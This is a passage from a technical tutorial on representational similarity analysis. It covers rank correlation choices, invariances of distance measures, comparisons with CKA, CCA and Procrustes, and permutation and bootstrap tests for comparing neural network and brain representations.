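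Cosine similarity is hard to interpret for ordinary distances because they are all positive, so two lists of them point in roughly the same direction even if they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated RDMs whose entries scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.036 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

Kendall's tau-a checks whether both networks put every two entries in the list in the same order. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. In the four-stimulus example, there are 15 comparisons, and the networks differ only on whether cat and dog are closer than car and truck, so the score is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867. The Spearman correlation for the same two RDMs is 0.943, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation from another.

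Schütt and colleagues simulated brain scans from the layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compared how well each measure identified the layer the data came from. The rank measures performed about as well as one another and at least as well as Pearson and cosine, while requiring fewer assumptions. Versions of Pearson and cosine that account for the dependence among RDM entries did better still. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, whether cosine or Pearson worked better depended on the brain area. The simulation results support using ranks, but they come from noisy measurements of one fairly small network, so ranks could still work poorly for a wide language-model layer whose distances are nearly all equal.

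### When a model predicts many ties

Spearman's correlation has a flaw when one of the RDMs contains many identical values, as happens when researchers compare a network with a hypothesis such as "animals are alike, vehicles are alike, and the two groups differ". The RDM for that hypothesis has only two values above the diagonal, one for pairs within a group and one for pairs across groups. Spearman's correlation gives tied entries the average of the ranks they occupy.

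The problem appears when we compare two hypotheses about model A, the network to be explained. One is the category hypothesis just described. The other, the detailed hypothesis, ranks all six pairs, some of them incorrectly.

| Pair | Rank in A | Detailed hypothesis | Category hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cat, car | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Cat, truck | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Dog, car | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
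| Dog, truck | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Car, truck | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Spearman with A** | | **0.77** | **0.83** |
| **Tau-a with A** | | **0.60** | **0.53** |
| **Rho-a with A** | | **0.77** | **0.69** |

Both hypotheses correctly rank the two within-group pairs below the four others. That leaves seven comparisons, one between the two within-group pairs and six among the others. The detailed hypothesis gets four of these right and three wrong, slightly better than guessing, while the category hypothesis predicts only ties. Spearman still gives the category hypothesis a higher score, because ties shrink the spread of its ranks and the formula divides by that spread. Tau-a divides by the total number of comparisons, tied or not, so ties don't raise the score.

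Nili and colleagues found this problem in a simulation. They generated noisy responses to 92 images for 12 simulated subjects and compared the results with several candidate RDMs, including the true one. The true RDM ranked first under tau-a, significantly ahead of every other candidate, but significantly below two category-based RDMs under Spearman. Pearson isn't a dependable replacement, since they found it less likely than tau-a to rank the true model above a simplified one with ties. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* uses tau-a because some of the models it tests predict ties.

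The drawback of tau-a is that it is slow to compute. For an RDM of 1,000 stimuli, checking every pair of entries directly takes about 125 billion comparisons. Faster algorithms avoid most of these comparisons, but Schütt and colleagues still describe tau as considerably slower than Spearman. The difference matters because researchers often need to recompute the score thousands of times.

They propose rho-a instead, a coefficient that the statistician Maurice Kendall described in 1948. Rho-a is the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties at random. A category hypothesis therefore gets the score it would earn, on average, by guessing the order within each group. Nobody has to do the guessing, because there is an exact formula:

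ρₐ = 12 Σxy / (m³ − m) − 3(m + 1)/(m − 1)

where x and y are the two ranks of an entry, with ties averaged, and m is again the number of entries. For the category hypothesis Σxy = 85.5, which gives 4.886 − 4.2 = 0.69. The documentation of a widely used Python toolbox, rsatoolbox's *Comparing RDMs*, now generally recommends rho-a over the other rank measures.

A trained network rarely produces tied distances unless they have been rounded. Without ties, rho-a and Spearman correlation are equal. Plain Spearman is therefore fine for most comparisons between networks, and the choice between the two matters mainly when one of the matrices represents a hand-built hypothesis.

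### What recent language-model papers use

There is no settled convention. Wu and Khosla use Spearman on the upper triangles, as do two 2026 papers that compare language models with people, *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* and *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*. The first of these two papers also uses Spearman a step earlier, to measure some of the dissimilarities inside each RDM. The two steps are separate decisions, so "we used Spearman" in a methods section can refer to either one.

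Some studies use Pearson correlation instead. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) uses it to track how closely a model's similarities match two idealized patterns, one based on meaning and one based only on which output is correct. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) had eight language models pick related words from lists or name associations freely. They used the answers to build similarity tables for 5,000 nouns, then compared these with the models' internal similarities. Because 5,000 nouns form about 12.5 million pairs, they sampled 500,000. The average Pearson correlation was 0.43 for picking from lists and 0.18 for free association.

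Both papers that use Pearson correlation compare similarities instead of dissimilarities. This doesn't change the score as long as both tables hold the same measure, because converting both tables reverses the sign of the correlation twice. Correlating a similarity table with a dissimilarity table reverses it once, so the score has the wrong sign.

Because papers differ in which correlation they use, each should name its measure and preferably report both Pearson and Spearman. Reporting both takes one more line of code, and a large gap between them is informative. Even then, scores from different papers may not be comparable. Wu and Khosla compute a separate baseline for each set of sentences and warn that absolute values are comparable within an experiment but not necessarily across experiments.

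### How to read the size of a score

A Spearman or Pearson score lies between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the two networks rank all stimulus pairs identically by distance (Spearman) or one network's distances are an increasing linear function of the other's (Pearson). A negative score means pairs close together in one network tend to be far apart in the other. Schütt and colleagues point out that even −1 is possible, because reversing the sign of every distance in an RDM and adding a large enough constant produces another valid set of distances. In practice, scores tend to be positive even for very different systems, because physically very similar stimuli tend to be close together in all of them.

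Intermediate correlations are harder to interpret and can look lower than the underlying match. The blog post *Effect sizes from representational similarity analysis are too small* illustrates this with a simulation that generated pairs of random vectors with a known correlation, turned each vector into a list of distances, and correlated the lists. The correlation between the distances was roughly the square of the original correlation. The post argues that the score of 0.49 between human and monkey visual cortex in the 2008 study by Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues could therefore reflect underlying dimensions that correlate at 0.70.

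The post includes a request for a proof but doesn't give one. The proof for squared distances is short. Suppose that networks A and B each represent the stimuli along one dimension, that the two dimensions match, and that the two values are jointly Gaussian across stimuli with correlation r.

1. Pick two stimuli at random. Let u be the difference between them in A and v the difference in B. Taking differences doubles both variances and the covariance, so u and v also have correlation r. They are jointly Gaussian with mean zero.
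2. Rescale u and v to have variance 1, which doesn't affect any correlation. Then v = ru + √(1 − r²) w, where w is Gaussian with variance 1 and independent of u.
3. Square it: v² = r²u² + 2r√(1 − r²) uw + (1 − r²)w².
4. Take the covariance of each term with u². The first contributes r² times the variance of u². The second contributes nothing, because w averages zero whatever u is. The third contributes nothing, because w is independent of u.
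5. u² and v² have the same variance, so dividing by it leaves a correlation of r².

The result extends to many dimensions because squared Euclidean distances add up across them. The squared distances still correlate at r² if the dimensions are independent, each matching pair of dimensions correlates at r, and the variances are in the same proportions in both networks. The correlation is lower if the proportions differ.

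The r² curve depends on those conditions and on the choice of measure. The post used absolute differences instead of squared ones, and reports that its points fell slightly below the curve for unidentified reasons. The absolute differences probably explain most of that gap. For one Gaussian dimension with r = 0.70, the exact correlation between absolute differences is 0.45, compared with 0.49 for squared ones. Spearman's correlation is also a little lower. With many similar dimensions, the squared distances are close to jointly Gaussian, and the standard conversion, (6/π) arcsin(r²/2), gives 0.47.

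Taking the square root of an RSA score is meaningful only if the researcher assumes that all the dimensions match about equally well, which is often what the comparison is meant to find out. When matching dimensions correlate to different degrees, the score is an average of their squared correlations, weighted towards the dimensions with the most variance. A score of 0.49 could therefore come from 100 dimensions that all correlate at 0.70, or from 49 dimensions that match perfectly and 51 of the same variance that are unrelated. Distances also discard direction, so a correlation of −0.70 gives 0.49 as well. According to the post, no correction is needed if the researcher cares about the distances themselves.

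The Spearman correlation can also be high when two representations have different shapes. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) describes 1,000 points sampled from the surface of a torus, the shape of a hollow doughnut, and then flattened onto a ring. A torus has two independent loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, but the flat ring has only the first. Flattening removes the second loop but barely changes the order of the distances, so the Spearman correlation between the two RDMs is 0.986.

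## What RSA ignores and how other measures differ

Flattening a torus onto a ring barely lowers the RSA score, and some other changes to a representation don't affect it at all. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call a measure invariant to a change if making that change to either representation never changes the score. The choice of measure therefore determines which differences between networks are ignored.

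### Changes that leave the score the same

An RSA score based on Euclidean distances is invariant to:

- **Rotation and reflection.** These multiply every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QᵀQ = I. The squared distance between a and b becomes (a − b)ᵀQᵀQ(a − b), which equals the old one. Reordering the units is a special case.
- **Translation.** A vector added to every stimulus's activations cancels when we subtract one stimulus from another.
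- **Uniform scaling.** Doubling every activation doubles every distance, which leaves the correlation unchanged.
- **Constant units.** A unit with the same activation for every stimulus adds zero to every distance.
- **Copied units.** Replacing each unit with k copies multiplies every distance by √k, which is uniform scaling again.

Adding constant units or copies of existing units widens a layer but can leave the RSA score unchanged, so layers of different widths can have a score of exactly 1. With Spearman's correlation, applying the same strictly increasing function to all of a layer's distances doesn't change the score either.

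The list is different for cosine and correlation distance:

| Change to one network's activations | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the units | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotate or reflect the space | Same | Same | Can change |
| Double every activation | Same | Same | Same |
| Add 1 to every activation | Same | Can change | Same |
| Add a different constant to each unit | Same | Can change | Can change |
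| Multiply each stimulus's vector by its own positive number | Can change | Same | Same |
| Add a unit that is always 0 | Same | Same | Can change |
| Add a unit that is always 5 | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Triple one unit | Can change | Can change | Can change |

RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to all orthogonal transformations, which is easy to miss. For example, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses correlation distance and describes RSA as invariant to them. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) have a correlation distance of 0.5. Reversing the sign of the first unit, which is a reflection, gives (−1, 2, 3) and (−1, 3, 2), and the correlation distance drops to 0.12. The Euclidean and cosine distances don't change.

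Subtracting each vector's mean removes its component along the direction in which all units increase equally, and rotating the representation changes which component is removed. In a layer with hundreds of units, this is one of hundreds of directions, so the effect is probably small unless a few directions account for most of the variance. Some language models do have such directions, and McCann's copies of Pythia appeared to differ by a random rotation. Cosine or Euclidean distance is therefore safer for comparing residual streams.

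### Stretching one unit

Tripling a single unit, by contrast, changes the shape of the cloud of points. In model A from the four-stimulus example, tripling the first unit moves dog to (3, 0), car to (12, 3) and truck to (12, 5). Cat and dog are now farther apart than car and truck, and cat is now farther from car than dog is from truck. The Spearman correlation between the old and new distances is 0.886.

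If one unit's activations triple and the next layer's weights from that unit shrink to a third of their size, the network computes the same function as before. RSA can still give a score below 1 when comparing the original layer with the rescaled one, even though both supply later layers with the same information. Proponents of RSA and of measures based on linear maps disagree mainly about whether this is a flaw.

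### What the distances still determine

RSA throws away the coordinates, but Euclidean distances preserve nearly everything else. If we know every pairwise distance exactly, we know the arrangement of the points up to rotation, reflection and translation, as *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) notes. Classical scaling is a procedure that recovers it:

1. Square every distance in the RDM.
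2. Subtract each row's mean and each column's mean, add back the overall mean, and multiply by −½. This "double centering" gives the table of inner products XXᵀ, where X is the activation matrix after subtracting each unit's average over the stimuli.
3. Find the eigenvectors of that table and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. The results are the coordinates.

For three stimuli with distances cat–dog 1, dog–car 2 and cat–car 3, the table's diagonal entries for cat, dog and car are 16/9, 1/9 and 25/9. The recovered positions along a line are −4/3, −1/3 and 5/3, which reproduce the original distances.

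Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the distances, but with many points this order nearly determines how the points are arranged. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, shows that as points fill up a region of a space with a fixed number of dimensions, any other arrangement in that space with the same order of distances must approach the original, up to rotation, reflection, translation and scale. Roger Shepard argued this in 1966 for a continuous region, and Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved a version for growing finite samples in 2014. Arias-Castro also shows that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap in the sample. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove a similar result for cosine similarities between points on a sphere.

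These theorems assume far fewer dimensions than points. Halving the gaps between points in d dimensions takes about 2ᵈ times as many points, or 1,024 times as many for d = 10, so the theorems are of little use for a layer that uses hundreds of dimensions.

When a network can have more units than there are stimuli, the order of the distances between stimuli may barely constrain the shape of the representation. Suppose one network represents 1,000 sentences, and a second has the same units plus one extra unit for each sentence. Each extra unit has activation s for its own sentence and zero for all the others. Any two sentences differ on exactly two of the extra units, so every squared distance grows by 2s². The order of the distances stays the same, so the Spearman correlation between the two networks' distances is 1 however large s is. But when s is large, all the sentences in the second network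 are almost equally far apart.

Even exact distances can't show which unit encodes which information, because any rotation leaves them unchanged. RSA ignores this by design, so it can't be used to answer questions about individual units. Klabunde and colleagues describe a case where rotation clearly matters, in which the axes of word vectors have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

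### Five other ways to compare two layers

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most measures into two groups. Regression, canonical correlation and Procrustes-style distances fit a map between the two networks' units, while RSA and CKA compare the networks without fitting one. In the formulas below, X and Y are the two activation matrices with each unit's average activation subtracted, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

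**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)**, in its usual linear form, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator of linear CKA sums the squared inner products between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. This equals the sum, over all pairs of stimuli, of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between these two matrices, which are the tables of inner products that classical scaling produces. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, unless corrected, is biased upward in wide layers with few stimuli.

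**Procrustes comparison** finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings XQ closest to Y, usually after scaling both matrices so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The remaining distance is √(2 − 2t), where t is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. If the widths differ, researchers pad the narrower layer with units that are always zero. The padding is harmless because the fitted rotation doesn't depend on the order of the units.

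**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most highly. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and repeats this until no directions remain in the narrower layer. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Two common variants give less weight to minor directions. SVCCA first drops the directions with the least variance, and PWCCA weights each correlation by how much of the representation its direction accounts for.

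**Linear regression** predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other network's units. The score is the share of variance explained, and it depends on which network is the predictor. Neuroscientists call this measure linear predictivity and usually compute it on stimuli held out from the fit.

**Mutual nearest neighbors** finds the k stimuli closest to each stimulus in each network and reports the average fraction of these neighbors that the two networks share. It ignores the more distant stimuli.

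Here is how the measures compare on models A and B, which have two and three units:

| Measure | Score for A and B | Unequal widths | Changes that leave the score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | 0.94 | Compares n × n tables | Rotation, reflection, translation, uniform scaling, and any change that keeps the order of distances |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | Compares n × n tables | Rotation, reflection, translation, uniform scaling |
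| Procrustes | t = 0.98 | Pads with zeros | Rotation, reflection, translation, and uniform scaling if both matrices have length 1 |
| CCA | 1.00 | Stops at the smaller width | Translation and any invertible linear map |
| Regression | 1.00 (A from B), 0.96 (B from A) | Fits a rectangular matrix of weights | Any invertible linear map of the predictor; only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling of the target; translation of either |
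| Mutual nearest neighbors (k = 1) | 1.00 | Finds neighbors within each network | Any change that keeps each stimulus's k nearest neighbors |

Scores from different measures aren't on a common scale. For Procrustes, t = 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.22, but some papers report 1 minus the distance, which gives 0.78 for the same fit.

Mutual nearest neighbors is useful alongside RSA when distances are close in value. In the earlier example of two networks that agreed only about which of 1,000 sentences shared a topic, the Spearman correlation was about 0.03. With k = 9, each sentence's nearest neighbors in both networks would be the other nine sentences on its topic, so the overlap would be essentially 1.

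### How close RSA is to CKA

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centering step. In the linear case, if we build both RDMs from squared Euclidean distances, double center them as in classical scaling, and take their cosine similarity, we are comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ, which is linear CKA. The factor of −½ used in classical scaling cancels.

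Standard RSA omits CKA's double centering and replaces the distances with ranks, so the two measures can disagree. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that suitably standardized versions of RSA and CKA behave alike when two representations nearly match, but can disagree otherwise because they discard different information.

The network with 1,000 private units has a Spearman score of 1 with the original network for any s. If the original network spreads its variance evenly over k directions, linear CKA falls towards √(k/999) as s grows. For k = 20, this limit is 0.14. CKA seems the better guide here, since the private units far outweigh everything the networks share.

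CKA weights each direction in a representation by its variance, so a few dominant directions, such as the "rogue dimensions" found in GPT-2, can determine the score. Ranking the distances in RSA limits the influence of a few very large ones, but it doesn't correct distances that already depend mostly on a single unit. CKA also can't be negative, so it can't distinguish opposite arrangements from unrelated ones.

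RSA and CKA often lead to similar conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared them on brain scans and found that their scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA gave relatively higher alignment in an area that responds to objects and lower alignment in early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's emphasis on dominant components.

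### Why invertible maps are a problem in wide layers

Models A and B get a CCA score of 1 regardless of how similar they are, because model B has three units and there are only four stimuli. After centering, three independent units can reproduce any pattern of activation over four stimuli, so model B would get a score of 1 with any other two-unit model.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), the paper that popularized CKA for neural networks, proves a general version. It applies to two layers of the same width whose activation vectors for the n stimuli are linearly independent, which requires a width of at least n.

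1. Because the vectors are independent, some invertible matrix M turns one activation matrix into the other, so XM = Y.
2. Suppose a measure s is invariant to every invertible linear map. Then s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) for any third representation Z.
3. Therefore s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z). The measure gives X and Y the same score with everything.

A measure that is invariant to stretching usually couldn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one when given 1,000 sentences and layers of 4,096 units. RSA and CKA avoid this problem because they aren't invariant to stretching.

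More stimuli would also solve this problem, as would testing a fitted map on held-out stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on sample size. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues had defended invariance to invertible linear maps by arguing that the next layer can undo any such map. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such a map still affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which activations vary most. They also observe that networks trained from different random starts share their largest directions of variation. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in these directions or only in directions with very little variation.

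Stretching shouldn't matter if the question is what a later layer could extract, but it should matter if the question is how the network arranges its inputs. RSA is the more natural choice for the second question.

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a practical test. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, each from a different random initialization. For each layer in one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

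| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

The result did a lot to establish CKA, but it is limited evidence about language models. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best. They didn't test RSA at all.

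### Which measures track behavior

Matching layers is a fairly artificial goal. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) asked instead whether networks with similar representations also behave alike. They used 19 vision models, some untrained, and 20 image datasets. For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from the next-to-last layer, and compared the classifiers' predictions and mistakes. Across pairs of models, they then correlated similarity in behavior with similarity in representation.

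Wu and colleagues, from the same group, instead judged each similarity measure by how well it separated families of vision models. They compared 35 models from six families, defined by design and training method. Their statistic, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the two sets of scores.

| Measure | Correlation with behavior (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) |
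|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 1.02 (SVCCA), 1.55 (PWCCA) |

In both studies, the measures that preserve distances did better than the ones that allow any linear map. Bo and colleagues think linear predictivity does badly because it is too flexible. It gives high scores even between trained and untrained networks. Its poor performance is somewhat surprising, since their behavioral test used linear classifiers, which can themselves undo a stretch.

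The correlations with behavior may depend heavily on the untrained models. Every behavioral measure separated trained from untrained networks with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none separated architecture families with a d′ above 0.61. A similarity measure could therefore correlate well with behavior just by separating trained from untrained networks. Procrustes did this with a d′ of 3.73, compared with about 0.55 for linear predictivity. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at such coarse distinctions, so their results are weaker evidence about which measure to use for comparing two well-trained models.

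The RSA in their study also isn't quite standard, because they used Kendall's rank correlation on correlation distances. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 3.95 as the group's later paper, but describes the final step as a Spearman correlation rather than the Pearson correlation described in the later paper.

RSA's first place for separating model families isn't clearly an advantage. If different designs hardly affect behavior, a measure that separates them sharply is picking up differences that may not matter for the task. According to the earlier paper, models from different families do sometimes converge. Soft matching was the best single measure for telling designs apart in Bo's study. It pairs units directly and lets one unit split its match among several. Unlike RSA, it is sensitive to which unit carries which information.

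### A benchmark that includes language models

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 24 measures on graph, language and image networks, and its version of RSA uses correlation distance and Spearman correlation. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models whose training differed in a known way: partly random labels, a planted shortcut to the answer, or altered inputs. The last checks whether the measure rates layers as less similar the farther apart they are.

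No measure did best on every test. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. RSA didn't stand out overall, but it did well on some tests. It ordered layers almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 in BERT and 0.97 in the image classifier ResNet18, which partly fills the gap left by Kornblith and colleagues. It was also the best of all 24 measures at separating ResNet18 models by how much their training images had been altered. For BERT models trained to classify movie reviews, RSA's correlation with differences in predictions was 0.44, compared with 0.48 for CKA and 0.54 for a version of nearest-neighbor overlap.

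RSA did poorly on the random-label test, possibly because it is invariant to the overall size of the activations. For the same BERT models, RSA scored 0.48, and Procrustes with both matrices scaled to length 1 scored 0.49. Without that scaling, Procrustes scored 0.86. Subtracting one table of Euclidean distances from the other, which also keeps the scale, scored 0.91. Much of the evidence that a model had memorized random labels was apparently in the size of its activations. A researcher who suspects that two models differ in activation size can report the average distance in each RDM next to the RSA score.

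For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation. Distance correlation falls between RSA and CKA because it double-centers the Euclidean distances rather than their squares. They tested only BERT, ALBERT and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned as classifiers, and used only the last hidden layer except in the layer test. The ranking could easily be different for the middle layers of a large general-purpose model. Computing CKA as well as RSA takes little extra computation, and if the two disagree by a lot, it is worth checking for dominant directions or bunched distances before interpreting either score.

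## How to test a score and judge its reliability

With any measure, the score depends on the stimuli in the set, and two unrelated networks rarely score exactly zero. The researcher therefore has to show that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the score, and estimate how much the score would change with other stimuli. Textbook formulas for a correlation's p-value and confidence interval are unsuitable because they assume independent observations, and the entries of an RDM aren't independent.

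### Why 4,950 pairs are not 4,950 observations

With 100 stimuli, the upper triangle of an RDM has 4,950 entries. If they were independent, the correlation between two unrelated RDMs would have a standard deviation of 1/√4,949, or about 0.014. A score of 0.10 would then be seven standard deviations above zero, and a statistics package would give a p-value of about two in a trillion.

But there are only 100 stimuli, and each one enters 99 pairs. A very long sentence, for example, may be far from all the others, which makes 99 entries high for a single reason. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for vectors of pure noise, two squared Euclidean distances correlate at 0.25 if they share a stimulus and are uncorrelated otherwise. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃ both contain x₁, so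 they correlate at 0.5, and by the earlier proof about squared Gaussian differences, their squares correlate at 0.5² = 0.25.

With 100 stimuli, each entry in a dissimilarity matrix shares a stimulus with 196 others, so even a correlation of 0.25 between such entries makes the score much more variable. If two unrelated networks have random Gaussian activations, the standard deviation of their score is about 0.05, compared with 0.014 if the entries were independent. A score of 0.10 is then only about two standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of about 0.05. A researcher who used the textbook 5% threshold, a score of 0.028 in either direction, would wrongly call almost 60% of these unrelated pairs related.

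The dependence can also be stronger or weaker than this. If each stimulus had a fixed number and every distance were the sum of its two stimuli's numbers, the standard deviation would be 0.10, the same as for 100 independent observations. But correlation distances between random vectors are uncorrelated even when they share a stimulus, so for them the textbook figure would be about right. Real sentences fall somewhere in between, and it's hard to know in advance where. The safest test therefore preserves the dependence, however strong it is.

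### The stimulus permutation test

The usual choice is to shuffle the stimuli instead of the individual distances. This is called the Mantel test, after a procedure that the statistician Nathan Mantel published in 1967. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) lists its steps. Mantel added up the products of matching distances, whereas RSA would normally use Spearman's correlation:

1. Compute the RSA score.
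2. Draw a random reordering of the n stimuli.
3. Reorder the rows and columns of one RDM together in this way, and leave the other RDM alone.
4. Compute the score again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 9,999.
6. The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the original, counting the original as one of them.

Shuffling the rows and columns of one network's distance matrix in the same order keeps each stimulus's distances together. For example, a very long sentence that was far from every other stimulus is still far from them, but it is now matched with a different sentence in the other network. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses this joint shuffling to test similarity matrices.

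With four stimuli there are only 24 orderings, so we can check them all. Here are the Spearman scores for models A and B when we relabel model B's stimuli:

| Relabeling of model B | Number | Score with model A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.943 |
| Swap cat with truck and dog with car | 1 | 0.943 |
| Any other that keeps the animals paired and the vehicles paired | 6 | 0.371 to 0.829 |
| Any that breaks up the two pairs | 16 | Below 0 |

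Two of the 24 orderings reach 0.943, so p = 2/24 = 0.083, which doesn't pass the conventional 5% threshold despite the high score. Even a perfect score couldn't have a p-value below 1/24 = 0.042. Shuffling the six distances individually would give p = 6/720 = 0.0083, which is ten times too small.

Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven stimuli, because six allow only 720 orderings. Their toolbox requires 20.

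Passing the test means only that the two RDMs are related in some way. Schütt and colleagues call this a low bar that most models should pass. In the example, every relabeling that keeps the animals paired and the vehicles paired scores at least 0.371. Much of the 0.943 therefore comes from both models separating animals from vehicles. To test for agreement beyond that, a researcher can shuffle labels only within each group. The four possible orderings average 0.66, and the original scores highest, but with only four orderings its p-value is 0.25.

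The test also can't show that one model matches a network better than another. Nili and colleagues explain that shuffling simulates the null hypothesis that the RDMs are unrelated, but comparing two models requires the null hypothesis that both are equally related to the network.

Shuffling also assumes that nothing outside the representations links particular stimuli. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) describes brain scans in which two people saw 720 images in the same order. This inflated the agreement between them, possibly because the scanner picks up overlapping responses to consecutive images. A network that processes each stimulus separately doesn't have this problem.

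### Bootstrapping the stimuli

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary with a different set of stimuli, which a permutation test doesn't show. It treats the stimuli as a sample from a larger population. The researcher draws n stimuli from the original n with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, then takes the matching rows and columns from both RDMs and recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores estimates the original score's standard error.

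When stimuli are resampled with replacement, a stimulus drawn twice has a distance of zero from its own copy in every network. With 100 stimuli, these zeros make up an average of 1% of the entries in each resampled RDM. They can greatly inflate a Pearson score when the other distances are close together. For example, if two unrelated RDMs have entries that scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.036, the extra zeros would raise their Pearson correlation from 0 to about 0.89, but their Spearman correlation to only 0.03. Schütt and colleagues leave these entries out.

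They checked the method on their simulated AlexNet brain scans. For each setting, they simulated 100 experiments and compared the bootstrap's estimate with how much the scores actually varied. The estimate was accurate with 40 or more stimuli but too large with fewer, which makes the test overcautious.

Recomputing the score on random halves of the stimuli is a simple alternative to sampling them with replacement. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* did this for its scores between people, using 1,000 random halves of 500 images each. No stimulus appears twice in a half, so there are no false zeros from comparing a stimulus with itself. If the score behaves roughly like an average over stimuli, the standard deviation across halves is a reasonable estimate of the standard error for the full set.

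To find out whether network A is closer to B than to C, a researcher should compute both scores on the same resampled stimuli and look at the spread of the difference. The two scores tend to rise and fall together, so comparing their separate error bars can hide a reliable difference. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation* computes its differences this way.

### When people or training runs vary too

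In brain studies, scores also vary from person to person. Scores vary similarly between trained copies of a network, which matters if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the network's design rather than about one copy.

Ignoring the variation between stimuli can greatly increase the rate of false positives. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then compared them on a smaller sample of those stimuli. Tests that allowed only for differences between people produced a false winner more often as the number of people grew, reaching 60% of the time with 40 people instead of the intended 5%. Adding people makes it clearer which model does better on that sample, but not which does better in general. For the same reason, training more copies of a network can't make up for an unrepresentative set of sentences.

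The obvious fix is to resample people and stimuli at the same time, but this overestimates the variance. Let P be the variance due to people, S the variance due to stimuli, and N the variance due to measurement noise, including anything specific to one person's response to one stimulus. For large samples, the bootstraps give:

| Resampled | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| People only | P + N |
| Stimuli only | S + N |
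| Both at once | P + S + 3N |

The correct total is P + S + N, but resampling both gives P + S + 3N, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct this by doubling the two single-bootstrap estimates and subtracting the double-bootstrap estimate, which gives 2(P + N) + 2(S + N) − (P + S + 3N) = P + S + N. For example, if P = 2, S = 3 and N = 1, the three bootstraps give 3, 4 and 8, and the corrected estimate is 6 + 8 − 8 = 6, the correct total. Because each estimate is uncertain, they also keep the result from falling below either single-bootstrap estimate or rising above the double-bootstrap one.

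In simulations, the corrected two-factor bootstrap was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. A wrong layer of AlexNet significantly beat the true one in only 0.3% of cases. The correction also worked on recordings from mouse visual cortex. For two particular networks with no retrained copies, only the stimuli vary, so the ordinary bootstrap is enough.

### Whitened comparison

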